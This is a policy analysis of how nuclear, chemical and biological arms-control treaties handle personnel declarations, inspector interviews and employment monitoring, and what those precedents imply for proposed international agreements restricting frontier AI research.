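Scher and colleagues compare their proposed interviews with complementary access, during which they say inspectors "may interview operators". Inspectors do ask questions on such visits, but they rely more on practice than on the protocol's wording. The activities listed in Article 6 include looking around, taking environmental samples, measuring radiation and, at some locations, examining records, but not interviews. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, gives inspectors an express right to question staff. Article 6 does allow "other objective measures" that the Board has agreed, but an inspector who asks an operator what a room is for mostly depends on the operator's cooperation.

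A dispute with Iran showed the limits of this practice. In September 2005, after two and a half years of investigation, the IAEA told its Board that Iran should be more open than its safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol formally required, including by giving access to individuals, procurement documents and certain military workshops. The agency would not have needed to ask for access to individuals if inspectors had already had a right to question anyone they chose.

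Nuclear inspectors can also check some answers against physical evidence. If an operator says that a building has never held uranium, inspectors can wipe a surface and look for particles. To check an AI researcher's claim that she has stopped working on training methods, inspectors could look for files on her computer, but she or her employer could have deleted them.

The MIRI draft also differs from IAEA practice in who asks the questions and who answers them. IAEA inspectors work for an international organisation and mostly talk to staff at the site they are visiting. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could question people who had left the field years earlier. The Additional Protocol is a reasonable precedent for asking questions during a laboratory visit, but a weak one for summoning a former researcher by name.

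#### A citation to the wrong kind of inspection

Harack and colleagues write that the IAEA can interview "declared nuclear personnel" during safeguards inspections. Their footnote cites the IAEA's *Functions and Processes of the Regulatory Body for Safety*, a 2018 guide for the national authorities that regulate radiation risks. The guide's stated scope is the regulation of safety, which it defines as protecting people and the environment from those risks.

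This guide is for inspectors who work for their own governments. Such an inspector might ask a reactor operator about a faulty valve, but would not check whether the country had hidden a weapons programme from other states. The guide therefore does not support the footnote's claim, although the claim may well be right about safeguards inspectors.

The phrase "declared nuclear personnel" could also mislead a drafter into thinking that states give the IAEA a list of their nuclear staff, which the Additional Protocol does not require.

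The IAEA guide would be a better precedent for the domestic agency in Article IX of the MIRI draft. That agency would keep in contact with researchers and impose penalties. National nuclear regulators issue licences, carry out inspections and enforce rules, and the guide includes advice on authorising individuals as well as facilities. A regulator has to know whom it is licensing, but it can license people without giving their names to a foreign government.

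### Did the fund for Soviet scientists monitor their employment?

When the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its weapons scientists were left with little or no pay, and Western governments feared that some would sell their knowledge abroad. The International Science and Technology Center was established in 1994 to reduce that risk by keeping nuclear researchers in peaceful work and in touch with scientists in other countries. According to Scher and colleagues, it grew out of the Nunn-Lugar programme, an American effort begun in 1991 to secure and dismantle weapons of mass destruction in former Soviet states.

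It did this by funding civilian research. Scientists and their institutes proposed projects, and the centre paid the participants in the projects it approved. It held information about individuals because it had to know whom it was paying and what they had agreed to do. But participation was voluntary, and the centre had no general power to track scientists who never applied.

This makes the centre a weak precedent for the employment monitoring in Article IX, which would cover researchers whether or not they agreed. Suppose the invented laboratory stopped frontier training and a similar fund offered its 120 researchers grants for medical research. If 80 accepted, the fund would know their names and projects but would have no reason to know what the other 40 were doing. A government recruiting for a secret project would probably start with those 40. It might also approach some of the 80, because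 a grant for three days' work a week does not show what someone does on the other two working days.

The fund could require grant holders to report any change of job, and the monitors could then concentrate on the people who had turned the money down. The monitors would need a list of everyone eligible to identify those people, and the fund could not produce that list from its own applications.

The centre is a much better precedent for incentives, and Scher and colleagues also cite it for that purpose. An AI fund would have to compete with high salaries, but the cost need not be prohibitive. If each of the roughly 5,000 researchers they count at top AI companies received $400,000 a year, an invented figure, the total would be

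5,000 × $400,000 = $2 billion a year.

Two large governments could afford that, and a ban would remove many of the competing job offers.

The notes also mention two older programmes that targeted particular scientists. In the last months of the Second World War, the Alsos Mission captured German nuclear scientists and gathered information on Germany's progress towards a bomb. Project Overcast, later known as Operation Paperclip, recruited German rocket engineers to work for the United States. Scher and colleagues cite Overcast as evidence that a state can control researchers by paying them well. But the United States could choose these people because Germany was collapsing or already defeated. Neither programme shows that a government would agree to let a rival track its scientists.

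### Can an American secrecy law support an international ban?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the category of Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication would be safe. Scher and colleagues explain that a 1954 act later let private companies see some of this information so that a civilian nuclear industry could develop. They would give the Research Controls division a role similar to the Commission's in deciding which AI research to restrict.

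The act is a precedent for one government controlling dangerous knowledge within its own territory. Congress needed no other country's consent to pass it, and no foreign inspector checked whether Americans obeyed it. It even restricted nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had helped develop the bomb. It is therefore an awkward model for an agreement under which rivals would have to share information about their research.

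The penalties that Scher and colleagues cite do not match those in the MIRI draft very closely either. They punish people for disclosing secret information without authorisation, whereas Article IX would punish people for conducting the research. Scher and colleagues also attribute the penalties to chapter 18 of the 1946 act, but that chapter is in the 1954 act. The mistake does not affect their point that a state can punish such offences severely.

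It matters more that nuclear controls began before the knowledge had spread widely. The Manhattan Project developed the bomb in secret, so in 1946 the American government already controlled most of the information it wanted to protect. AI companies and universities have published many of their methods, and thousands of people outside government know how to train a large model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that research is hard to ban when the private sector already has the relevant knowledge.

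#### Confidentiality and resident inspectors

Scher and colleagues suggest adapting the "third party rule" used by intelligence agencies to protect the people and governments described in verification reports. Under this rule, an agency cannot pass on information without permission from the agency that supplied it.

The rule would conflict with Article X. If Canada sent a researcher's name to the Coalition Technical Body, it could not, under that article, stop the name from reaching the American and Chinese governments. The rule could also keep information from oversight bodies, as the authors note, so it might protect an agency's secrets without helping a researcher whose record was wrong.

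The most relevant precedents for embedded auditors appear in the notes on chips. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. They spend long periods inside a private business, but they work for the government that regulates it.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty stationed foreign inspectors at former missile factories for up to 13 years. They could weigh vehicles leaving the sites and sometimes X-ray them, but they could not enter the factories. The treaty did not put a rival government's officials inside a company, whereas Article IX could.

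### What could other IAEA tools reveal about researchers?

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes beyond the examples the drafters chose. She lists 24 tools the IAEA uses to assess national nuclear programmes and looks for equivalents in two areas of AI, model development and computing hardware, but does not treat the workforce as a separate area.

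She judges how practical each tool would be by its complexity, whether it needs international cooperation, who would be willing to use it, and whether it could start within a year. Of the three tools she discusses in detail, she rates one high, one medium and one low. These ratings are her own judgements, not the results of trials, and they measure how easy a tool would be to set up more than how often it would catch cheating.

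#### A database of public information

The highly rated tool is the Open Source Information System, the IAEA's internal database of public material. It collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software labels each item with details such as the country, facility and publisher or author, and predicts its relevance. Analysts then check the entries and correct the labels, which takes them five minutes to an hour a day.

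Independent researchers could build an AI version without permission from governments or companies. Krawec would include research papers, collaborations, conference proceedings and patents. She suggests labels for country, company, model and hardware, but does not mention authors. An author label would be simple to add, and would turn the database into a partial list of researchers without any state declaration.

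Such a list could help inspectors check a personnel declaration. Suppose the invented laboratory's state named 120 researchers, and the database contained recent papers by 85 people who gave the laboratory as their employer. If the state had declared 80 of those 85, inspectors could ask about the other five, who might be visiting students or staff the state had left out. The database would not cover anyone who had never published.

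When researchers stop publishing, it can also be a sign of a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals, and he correctly suspected a secret bomb project. This sign would be harder to interpret in AI, because companies already keep many results secret for commercial reasons. A ban on publishing restricted research would make it harder still, since researchers who obeyed the ban would also stop publishing.

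The IAEA's system is internal, but Krawec proposes making the AI version public so that more people can use it. Publishing information about models and chips seems sensible, but adding an author label would also give recruiters and hostile governments a directory of researchers.

#### Voluntary reports and lists of material

Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about research programmes or trade, and can report more often than once a year. In her AI version, companies would publish more about matters such as incidents, outside audits and safety tests. A state could volunteer a headcount in the same way, but it could leave out a secret team.

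The tool with the low rating is the physical inventory listing, which itemises the type, amount, form and location of all the nuclear material at a facility, and any changes since the previous report. The AI version would list a data centre's hardware, much like the MIRI draft's register of chips. Krawec considers the AI version impractical for now because it would need a central body with the power to demand the information.

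Inspectors can check nuclear inventories because material does not normally appear or disappear without explanation. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 200 and ships out 150, they should find about 550. Staff can be counted the same way, so a laboratory with 120 researchers that hires 20 and loses 15 should have 125. But this method cannot track what researchers know, because those who leave take their knowledge with them, and the laboratory may keep it too if they have taught their colleagues. An accurate list of names could therefore fail to show how many people were able to build a forbidden system.

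Krawec attributes much of the IAEA's success to comparing information from states, inspections and other sources. An AI agreement could likewise compare a headcount, a few interviews and a database of publications. Comparing them would be more reliable than using any one alone, provided the sources were independent. If a company gave inspectors a headcount and also published it online, the match would be very weak evidence that the number was correct.

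### The demand for names in Iraq

Iraq provides a clear precedent for requiring a named list. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441* (2002), as reproduced on the University of Texas web page *The Politics of Oil*, gave inspectors the right to receive "the names of all personnel currently and formerly associated" with Iraqi work on ballistic missiles and on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and with the related research and production facilities. Inspectors could also interview people without Iraqi officials present, a stronger right than the MIRI draft would give. But the council imposed these terms on one state that it had already found in breach of its disarmament obligations. It called the resolution a "final opportunity to comply" and warned of "serious consequences" if Iraq did not. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441*, inspectors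 had been unable to work in Iraq since 1998, when the United States and Britain bombed the country.

Drafters could still learn from the council's phrase "formerly associated", which covered scientists who might have moved to a university or retired. Article IX has a similar reach. The resolution shows that such names can be useful to inspectors, but not that states would agree to exchange them.

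| Precedent | Who was bound, and how | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | States that agreed to it | Declaring research sites; questions during visits, by practice |
| IAEA safety guide | Nobody directly; it advises national regulators | Licensing and inspection by a state's own agency |
| International Science and Technology Center | Scientists who applied for grants | Incentives, and limited monitoring of those who accepted |
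| Atomic Energy Act | People under American law | National secrecy rules and penalties |
| Resolution 1441 | Iraq, under threat of force | A named list and private interviews, imposed on one state |

The nuclear precedents support interviews during inspections under a voluntary treaty, preferably with an express right to conduct them, which the Additional Protocol lacks. Support for employment monitoring is much weaker, because the Soviet scientists chose to take part. None of the precedents offers a voluntary model for listing researchers and engineers by name. States negotiated the Additional Protocol soon after learning that inspectors had missed Iraq's secret programme, when the case for intrusive declarations was unusually strong. Even then, they agreed to describe their research and say where it took place, but not to name the people who did it.

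## What do the chemical and biological weapons conventions require on personnel?

The chemical and biological weapons treaties come closer to requiring states to declare personnel than the nuclear ones do, although neither requires a state to name its researchers. The Chemical Weapons Convention expressly allows inspectors to question plant staff. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed to report how many scientists, engineers and technicians work at their biodefence laboratories. Unlike Iraq in 2002, states accepted these arrangements without a threat of force.

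### What states declare about chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its declarations are based on substances, which it sorts into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 chemicals are dangerous but have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, in large quantities. A state has to declare a plant that handles more than one tonne a year of most Schedule 2 chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes a year of a Schedule 3 chemical.

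The declaration for a Schedule 2 plant gives the plant's name, address, owner or operator, main activities and production capacity, and the amount of each chemical it made, processed or consumed. It is a facility declaration, with no entry for the names or number of staff. Declarations of former weapons factories are more detailed, but they too describe buildings, equipment and products, not the workforce.

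Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit declared sites to check that the declarations are accurate, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for a model United Nations. States do not have to declare laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine, so some of the chemists who know most about nerve agents work at places that no declaration covers.

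### The right to question plant staff

Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives inspectors "the right to interview any facility personnel" to establish relevant facts. Inspectors do not need a list of staff beforehand and can question a shift manager or technician they meet. The annexes are as legally binding as the main articles, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* on the US government's website for the treaty.

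Representatives of the inspected state attend the interview and may object to a question as irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team disagrees, the team puts the question in writing and the state replies. Suppose inspectors at the invented data centre asked an engineer to tell them who had used the chips on a particular weekend. If her government objected, the answer would come from the government, the party under suspicion. The inspectors could still record the refusal in their report. If the state's cooperation fell below the required standard, the head of the OPCW would have to ask it for an explanation.

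These safeguards protect the state more than the employee. Part II does not mention an employee's right to refuse to answer, bring a lawyer or speak to inspectors alone. It does limit inspectors to information they need for the inspection, and their report is confidential.

The right to interview also covers only "facility personnel". This excludes a chemist who left five years ago, whereas the MIRI draft's interviews could cover anyone who had previously worked on restricted topics. The chemical convention extends interviews beyond facility personnel only after an alleged attack. Part XI of the annex, *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, lets inspectors interview victims, eyewitnesses and the medical staff who treated them, wherever these people work.

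Part II does require one list of names, that of proposed inspectors. The OPCW must send every member their names, nationalities and ranks, and a state can reject any of them. But once a state has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from that team. The MIRI draft also provides for lists of approved inspectors, but has no rule to stop a state from withdrawing its approval at the last minute.

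Governments have to explain these rights to the affected companies. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells plants that inspectors can ask questions and examine records. DESNZ, the British department responsible for the inspections, publishes a guide to help plant staff prepare.

### How the chemical convention reaches individuals

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to pass criminal laws prohibiting people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids to states. Each state must also apply those laws to its own nationals anywhere in the world. A chemist from a member state who made a nerve agent in a country outside the treaty would still be committing a crime under his own country's law.

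The United States put the Chemical Weapons Convention into domestic law through the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The act makes it a crime for anyone to knowingly develop, produce, possess or use a chemical weapon, and it covers Americans abroad. It also requires companies to keep records, file reports and admit inspectors. If an owner refuses entry, the government can ask a judge for a warrant. The treaty binds the state rather than individuals, but under the act an employee who knowingly obstructs an inspection, such as a plant manager who turns inspectors away, can go to prison for up to a year.

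Scher and colleagues cite the act as a precedent for regulating private industry, but in their notes on chips, not those on researchers. If an AI treaty required headcounts, a national law could similarly require laboratories to report their staff numbers to a ministry, and could punish managers who falsified them.

Prosecutors also used the 1998 act against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman with no connection to weapons. She had spread irritant chemicals on the door handle, car and mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned her conviction under the act because Congress had not clearly meant it to cover a local assault. A broadly worded law against AI research could similarly apply to a student who found a faster training method for a class project.

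The AI drafts copy the duty to legislate but not the requirement that the laws cover nationals abroad. The MIRI draft would require states to prevent Banned Research by entities "within [their] jurisdiction" and to penalise "domestic researchers". Miotti's treaty also refers to developers under a state's jurisdiction. A government could interpret jurisdiction to include its nationals overseas, but neither draft requires it to. A researcher could therefore move to a country outside the agreement and continue her work without committing a crime at home. Wording like Article VII's would close that gap.

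Drafters could also borrow from national laws on chemical weapons. Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act*, for example, rules out superior orders as a defence. Neither AI draft contains a similar rule, so scientists in a secret government AI project could argue that they had only followed instructions.

### The biological convention's staff numbers

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has been in force since 1975 but has no inspectorate. Its members are still discussing whether to add one, and the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification among the subjects of the talks. Since 1987, members have exchanged annual reports called confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' web page *Confidence Building Measures*. States agreed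 to the reports at review conferences, so the duty to submit them is political and not part of the treaty.

Form A has two main parts. The first covers laboratories with the highest level of biological containment. A state gives each laboratory's name, location, funding, size and activities, but not its staff. The second covers national biodefence programmes, which study how to protect people against biological weapons. In this part, the state reports staff numbers and completes a separate form for every facility, public or private, that devotes a substantial proportion of its resources to the programme.

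The table applies the staffing and publication fields in UNODA's *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures* to the invented laboratory's main office. It splits the 120 "others" into technicians and support staff.

| Field on the biodefence form | Possible entry for the laboratory's main office |
|---|---|
| Total number of personnel | 310 |
| Military; civilian | 0; 310 |
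| Scientists | 100 |
| Engineers | 90 |
| Technicians | 20 |
| Administrative and support staff | 100 |
| Scientific disciplines represented | Machine learning, statistics, computer science |
| Contractor staff (approximate number) | None |
| Publication policy | Managers approve each paper |
| Public papers from the past 12 months | Titles, with authors' names |

This is very close to the aggregate headcount that an AI treaty could require. The military and civilian figures could show whether an army had moved its own people into a laboratory. Many governments have already filled in such a form for work they consider sensitive.

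The form also partly defines whom to count. Under its instructions, the total includes people "contracted full time for more than six months", so a doctoral student on a six-month placement would not be counted. But the separate line for contractors can lead readers to count some people twice. Suppose the main office also used 40 contractors, 25 of them full time for more than six months. Its total would be 335 and its contractor line would show 40. A reader who added the two would get 375, although only 350 people worked there. An AI form should show how many contractors the total already includes.

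The list of papers includes their authors, so the headcount is not completely anonymous either. If 60 of the 100 researchers published during the year, a foreign government could learn 60 names from the form. These names would already be public, but the form would put them in one place and link them to a defence programme. An AI treaty could require only titles, although anyone could then look up the authors.

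#### How useful are the returns?

Returns are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. If thirty researchers left a laboratory on 2 January 2026, their departure might not appear in a return until April 2027, more than 15 months later. The BWC Implementation Support Unit also accepts late returns, explaining on its *How to submit* page that a late return is much better than none. By contrast, the MIRI draft would require states to update their chip registers at least every 90 days.

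For most of the system's history, fewer than half of the members filed a return each year. Each state decides whether to make its return public or share it only with other members. A 2024 preprint, *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, describes low participation, doubts about whether returns are complete and accurate, and a shortage of analysis. Even an accurate headcount is of little use if nobody compares it with the previous year's or asks why it has changed.

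The confidence-building measures under the Biological Weapons Convention do not let anyone visit a laboratory to count its staff. The Soviet Union took part in the first exchanges of information while running a secret biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of employees. States added staffing fields to the forms only in 1991, but a government willing to hide whole institutes could just as easily have left their staff out of the totals.

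The Biological Weapons Convention's biodefence form shows that states will agree to report staff numbers, but it doesn't show that those numbers would reveal a violation. An AI agreement could improve on the form by making these reports compulsory and letting inspectors check them, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemical plants.

Neither the MIRI draft nor Miotti's treaty cites the form. The MIRI draft mentions the confidence-building measures only as an example of how members can strengthen a treaty without amending it. Miotti lists the chemical convention, but not the biological one, among his models. The omission is surprising in the MIRI draft, because its early stages include limited declarations and confidential exchanges between the United States and China. A headcount would fit there, since it would reveal much less than a list of names and would not initially need an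 inspectorate.

### What the AI drafts take from the chemical model

Like the chemical convention, Miotti's treaty and the MIRI draft start from physical items and their locations. The MIRI draft borrows much more from the convention, including short deadlines and challenge inspections of suspicious sites.

| Provision | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Chemicals, amounts and plants | Chips, amounts and facilities |
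| Travel to sites | Within 12 hours of a point of entry | Possibly within 12 hours of an international airport |
| Challenge inspection | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it | Needs consensus in the Executive Council |
| People leaving a challenged site | Exempt from inspection | Officials may inspect them |
| Interviews | Staff at the facility, with the state present | Current and former researchers; the home state may oversee |
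| Criminal law | Covers people on a state's territory and its nationals abroad | Covers entities within a state's jurisdiction |

The MIRI draft makes challenge inspections much weaker against its two most important members, the United States and China. Under the chemical convention, a state cannot stop an inspection of its own territory unless most of the council agrees, but under the draft either of these two countries could block one alone. The draft also allows no more than 20 challenge inspections a year in any country unless the council changes the limit. Even the chemical convention's rule is largely untested, since no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

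By contrast, Scher and colleagues added a power to inspect people leaving a site. They do not explain why, but the reason is probably that AI is easier to carry than large quantities of chemicals. An engineer could leave with a model on a small drive. A search might find the drive, but it would not find a training method that she had memorised.

### When the controlled item is knowledge

Chemical weapons inspectors can take a sample, leave part of it with the state and send the rest to at least two laboratories. If the state disputes the result, other chemists can test the part it kept. An interview can't be rechecked in the same way, because by the time a second interviewer repeats the questions, the researcher has had time to prepare and her employer knows what inspectors want to find out.

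Limits on chemicals also stay equally strict over time, since a hundred grams of sarin will be no deadlier in ten years. But the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored chips would in effect become looser as algorithms improved.

The Chemical Weapons Convention could leave chemists out of its declarations partly because a chemist needs a plant and raw materials to make weapons in large quantities. Scher and colleagues note that members have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. Destroying a factory sets a weapons programme back even if its former staff keep their knowledge. Closing an AI laboratory would achieve less if the staff could resume work on rented chips.

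Biology is a closer comparison in this respect. A small team can do dangerous work in an ordinary laboratory, and much of the equipment used for vaccines could also serve a weapons programme. It is therefore harder to tell a laboratory's purpose from its buildings and equipment, which may be why the biodefence form also covers staff, funding and publications. As long as frontier training needs thousands of chips, an AI treaty can rely mainly on the chemical model. If a few dozen chips became enough, there would be more reason to add something like the biodefence form.

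The biological measures depend on openness, however, which the MIRI draft would reduce. The measures encourage states to publish research related to the convention and recommend that basic research generally be unclassified. The original measures also promoted contacts between scientists, according to a United Nations paper on their history. Because the MIRI draft would stop the publication of Banned Research, a list of papers would no longer help to show whether a laboratory had given up that research.

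Form F, another of the biological convention's forms, could help cover the period before an AI agreement takes effect. It requires states to declare any offensive or defensive biological programmes they have run since 1 January 1946, with dates and a summary of the work. An AI version could cover past frontier training and add the number of researchers at each laboratory in its last year of unrestricted work. If the invented laboratory had reported 120 researchers for that year and only 70 in its first return under the treaty, inspectors would know to ask where the other 50 had gone.

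## What would a named list, a headcount and a facility declaration each show?

A headcount could show inspectors that 50 researchers had left a laboratory, but the inspectors would need names to find those researchers. A facility declaration would not show that anyone had left. Whether a state could realistically collect the names depends on how many people an agreement covers, and estimates of the relevant workforce range from under 150 to tens of millions.

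### How many people would states have to declare?

In the notes to Article IX of the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues based their figure of 5,000 researchers at top AI companies on the people credited in reports or announcements for six models: 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, and 544 in total for the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. They raised the total from 2,708 to 5,000 to allow for other companies, including Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish enough detail to count, so nearly half of the estimate is a guess.

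Their count is also rough for the part it covers. Each company decides whom to credit, and someone who changed employers could appear on two lists. The six models came out between early 2024 and August 2025, so the total does not describe the workforce on any one date. Counts for the same model also differ. Baker and colleagues found 529 contributors to Llama 3, while Scher and colleagues found 559.

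The companies have grown since then. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from 940 at the end of 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Many of those employees are not researchers or engineers, but 5,000 now looks low as a count of the whole industry's technical staff.

Scher and colleagues think a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. Their evidence is a 2025 interview in which David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI research lab, said there were "sub-150" people he would trust with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model. That is one executive's opinion, and he may not know the best researchers in other countries. A government running a secret project could also make do with people he would not have chosen.

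The larger figures are less useful. The notes give about 70,000 attendees at top AI conferences but do not cite a source. Attendees include students and recruiters, and someone who went to three conferences may be counted three times. The figure would also leave out researchers whose employers keep them from attending.

For hardware, Scher and colleagues added up the entire workforces of ten companies, using figures from 2023 to 2025, and rounded the total of 896,000 up to a million. Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones, account for more than half of it. Scher and colleagues suggest that only a few thousand of these employees may be crucial researchers. They also estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, based partly on the 4.8 million students who have taken one popular online course.

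| Group | Estimated size | Most practicable declaration |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Named list, if states could agree on who belongs |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000, probably more by now | Named list |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | Headcount by employer |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | About a million | Facility declaration, perhaps with company headcounts |
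| People with basic AI knowledge | Millions or tens of millions | None |

A register of 5,000 names would be a modest administrative task. By comparison, the invented laboratory's data centre alone would add 20,000 chips to the MIRI draft's register. The shortest list would be harder to agree on, because there is no objective test of who is critical. A state could leave out a brilliant but little-known researcher and say it had never thought her important.

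### How would inspectors choose whom to interview?

Suppose that a state lists 5,000 researchers, 50 of whom work on a banned project, and that inspectors interview 200 people chosen at random from the list. On average, two of the 200 would be participants. If d is the chance that an interview with a participant reveals the project, the chance that at least one interview does so is about

1 − (1 − 0.01d)^200.

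The second column of results shows what would happen if inspectors interviewed 1,000 people instead.

| Chance that a participant reveals the project (d) | 200 interviews | 1,000 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 39% |
| Any value, with all 50 left off the list | 0% | 0% |

The formula is approximate because it allows inspectors to pick the same person twice, but correcting for this barely changes the results. The value of d matters much more, but nobody knows what it would be, and the state could lower it by choosing loyal staff and coaching them. If all 50 had rehearsed the same story, the second interview might also add little to the first, although the formula treats each interview as an independent chance.

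The interviews would also produce false alarms. If 1 per cent of innocent researchers seemed to be hiding something, about two of the 200 interviews would produce a false lead and put an innocent person under suspicion. With d at 0.2, the expected number of genuine leads is only 0.4, so inspectors would follow five false leads for every real one.

The last row of the table assumes that nobody on the list knows about the project. But a state might not be able to hide everyone, because other governments would notice if its most famous scientists were missing from the list. If it listed ten of the 50 and hid the rest, 200 interviews would have a 33 per cent chance of exposing the project if d is 1, and an 8 per cent chance if d is 0.2.

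The list therefore works as a sampling frame, the full set of entries from which statisticians draw a sample. A headcount alone does not identify anyone, so inspectors would have to visit a site, ask the employer for a staff roster and choose people from that. The headcount would still help them check the roster. If the state had declared 100 researchers at the invented laboratory's main office and the manager produced 92 names, inspectors could ask about the other eight.

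A state could also give inspectors a list to sample from without revealing every name. It could number its researchers from 1 to 5,000, add a random string to each entry, and give inspectors a hash of each one, the kind of short string that Baker and colleagues suggest for checking files. Without the random strings, a rival could hash the names it already knew and look for matches. Inspectors would then pick 200 numbers, and the state would reveal only those entries. Each entry would have to match its hash, so the state could not substitute somebody it had coached. The other 4,800 names would stay secret, but the state could still leave people off the list before numbering it.

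### What would reveal a missing person or site?

None of the three types of declaration can prove that no undeclared team exists, so inspectors would still need intelligence or a whistleblower's report. The types differ in how much outside evidence inspectors would need to contradict them.

One well-documented researcher missing from a named list can be enough to raise a question. Inspectors could also use the names to estimate how complete the list is. If they found 400 of the country's researchers in recent papers and 380 were on the list, the list would seem to cover 95 per cent of researchers. A list of 5,000 would then be missing about 260.

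That estimate assumes that researchers missing from the list publish as often as those on it. A government planning a secret project could choose people who had never published, so a good match would be weak evidence of honesty. A poor match would be more informative, though it would not prove cheating.

A headcount is much harder to contradict than a named list. If a state declared 5,000 researchers without saying where they worked, inspectors would have to identify 5,001 to prove the number wrong. Totals for each site would help, because inspectors could realistically find 101 researchers at an office declared to have 100. But a team at an undeclared site would not affect any of those totals.

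The decisive evidence against a facility declaration would be a building that the state had left out. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as around 10,000 H100s, but that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A facility declaration is therefore easiest to check when the banned project is large.

### What would a state give away?

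A foreign intelligence service could use a named list to decide whom to recruit, whose relatives to threaten or whose phone to break into. A short list of the 150 most important researchers would help it more than a list of 5,000 names, because it would not have to work out who mattered. Regular updates would also show when people changed jobs. If a dozen specialists in one technique moved to the same small company within a few months, a rival could guess what the company was building, even if the work was legal.

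Harack and colleagues call the tradeoff between transparency and security the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine. They write only that transparency "is believed to" make a state less secure, but a government that believes this may refuse to sign even if it is wrong.

A named list would reduce some researchers' privacy more than others'. The names of people credited on the six models are already public, though a state's list would add where they work and confirm that they are still there. Researchers at companies that do not publish credits would lose more privacy, and those in military laboratories would lose the most.

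A headcount reveals less than a named list. A rival could see that a laboratory had doubled its number of engineers, which might suggest a new project, but would not know whom to approach. Very small categories are an exception, since declaring that a site has one researcher nearly identifies that person. A facility declaration gives a rival a location to target, though it does not identify staff. Under Article XII of the MIRI draft, states could use military force against AI hardware as a last resort, so governments might be reluctant to disclose addresses their rivals did not already know.

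A review at Anthropic shows how secrecy can limit what an outside examiner reports, even when the company invited the examiner. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR could still publish its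 main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

States could protect researchers in a similar way by letting a trusted body see the names and report only whether the list seemed complete. But rivals would have to trust that body's judgement, and under the MIRI draft the CTB could not fill this role because it would have to share the names with the United States and China.

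### How do the three forms compare?

The comparison assumes that inspectors can visit declared sites and that states have some intelligence of their own.

| Question | Named list | Aggregate headcount | Facility declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors draw a random sample of staff? | Yes, from everyone on the list | Only with a roster, which they can compare with the declared total | Only with a roster, with no total for comparison |
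| What would suggest an omission? | A qualified person who is not listed | More staff than the declared total | A site or cluster that is not listed |
| Which change could it show? | A particular researcher moving or disappearing | A laboratory growing or shrinking | A site opening, closing or adding chips |
| What could a rival learn? | Whom to recruit, threaten or spy on | The size and growth of a programme | Where to look or attack |

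A named list would be most useful to inspectors who suspected that a state had moved its researchers to banned work. A headcount would be useful mainly for comparing several years' figures or checking a roster during a visit. If the suspected violation needed thousands of chips, a facility declaration would be a better place to start than either, and it would not expose any individual.

### Do staff numbers still measure research capacity?

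A headcount can also mislead if AI systems do much of the research. Figures Anthropic published in September 2026 show that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's own research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured. About 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, were running on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time.

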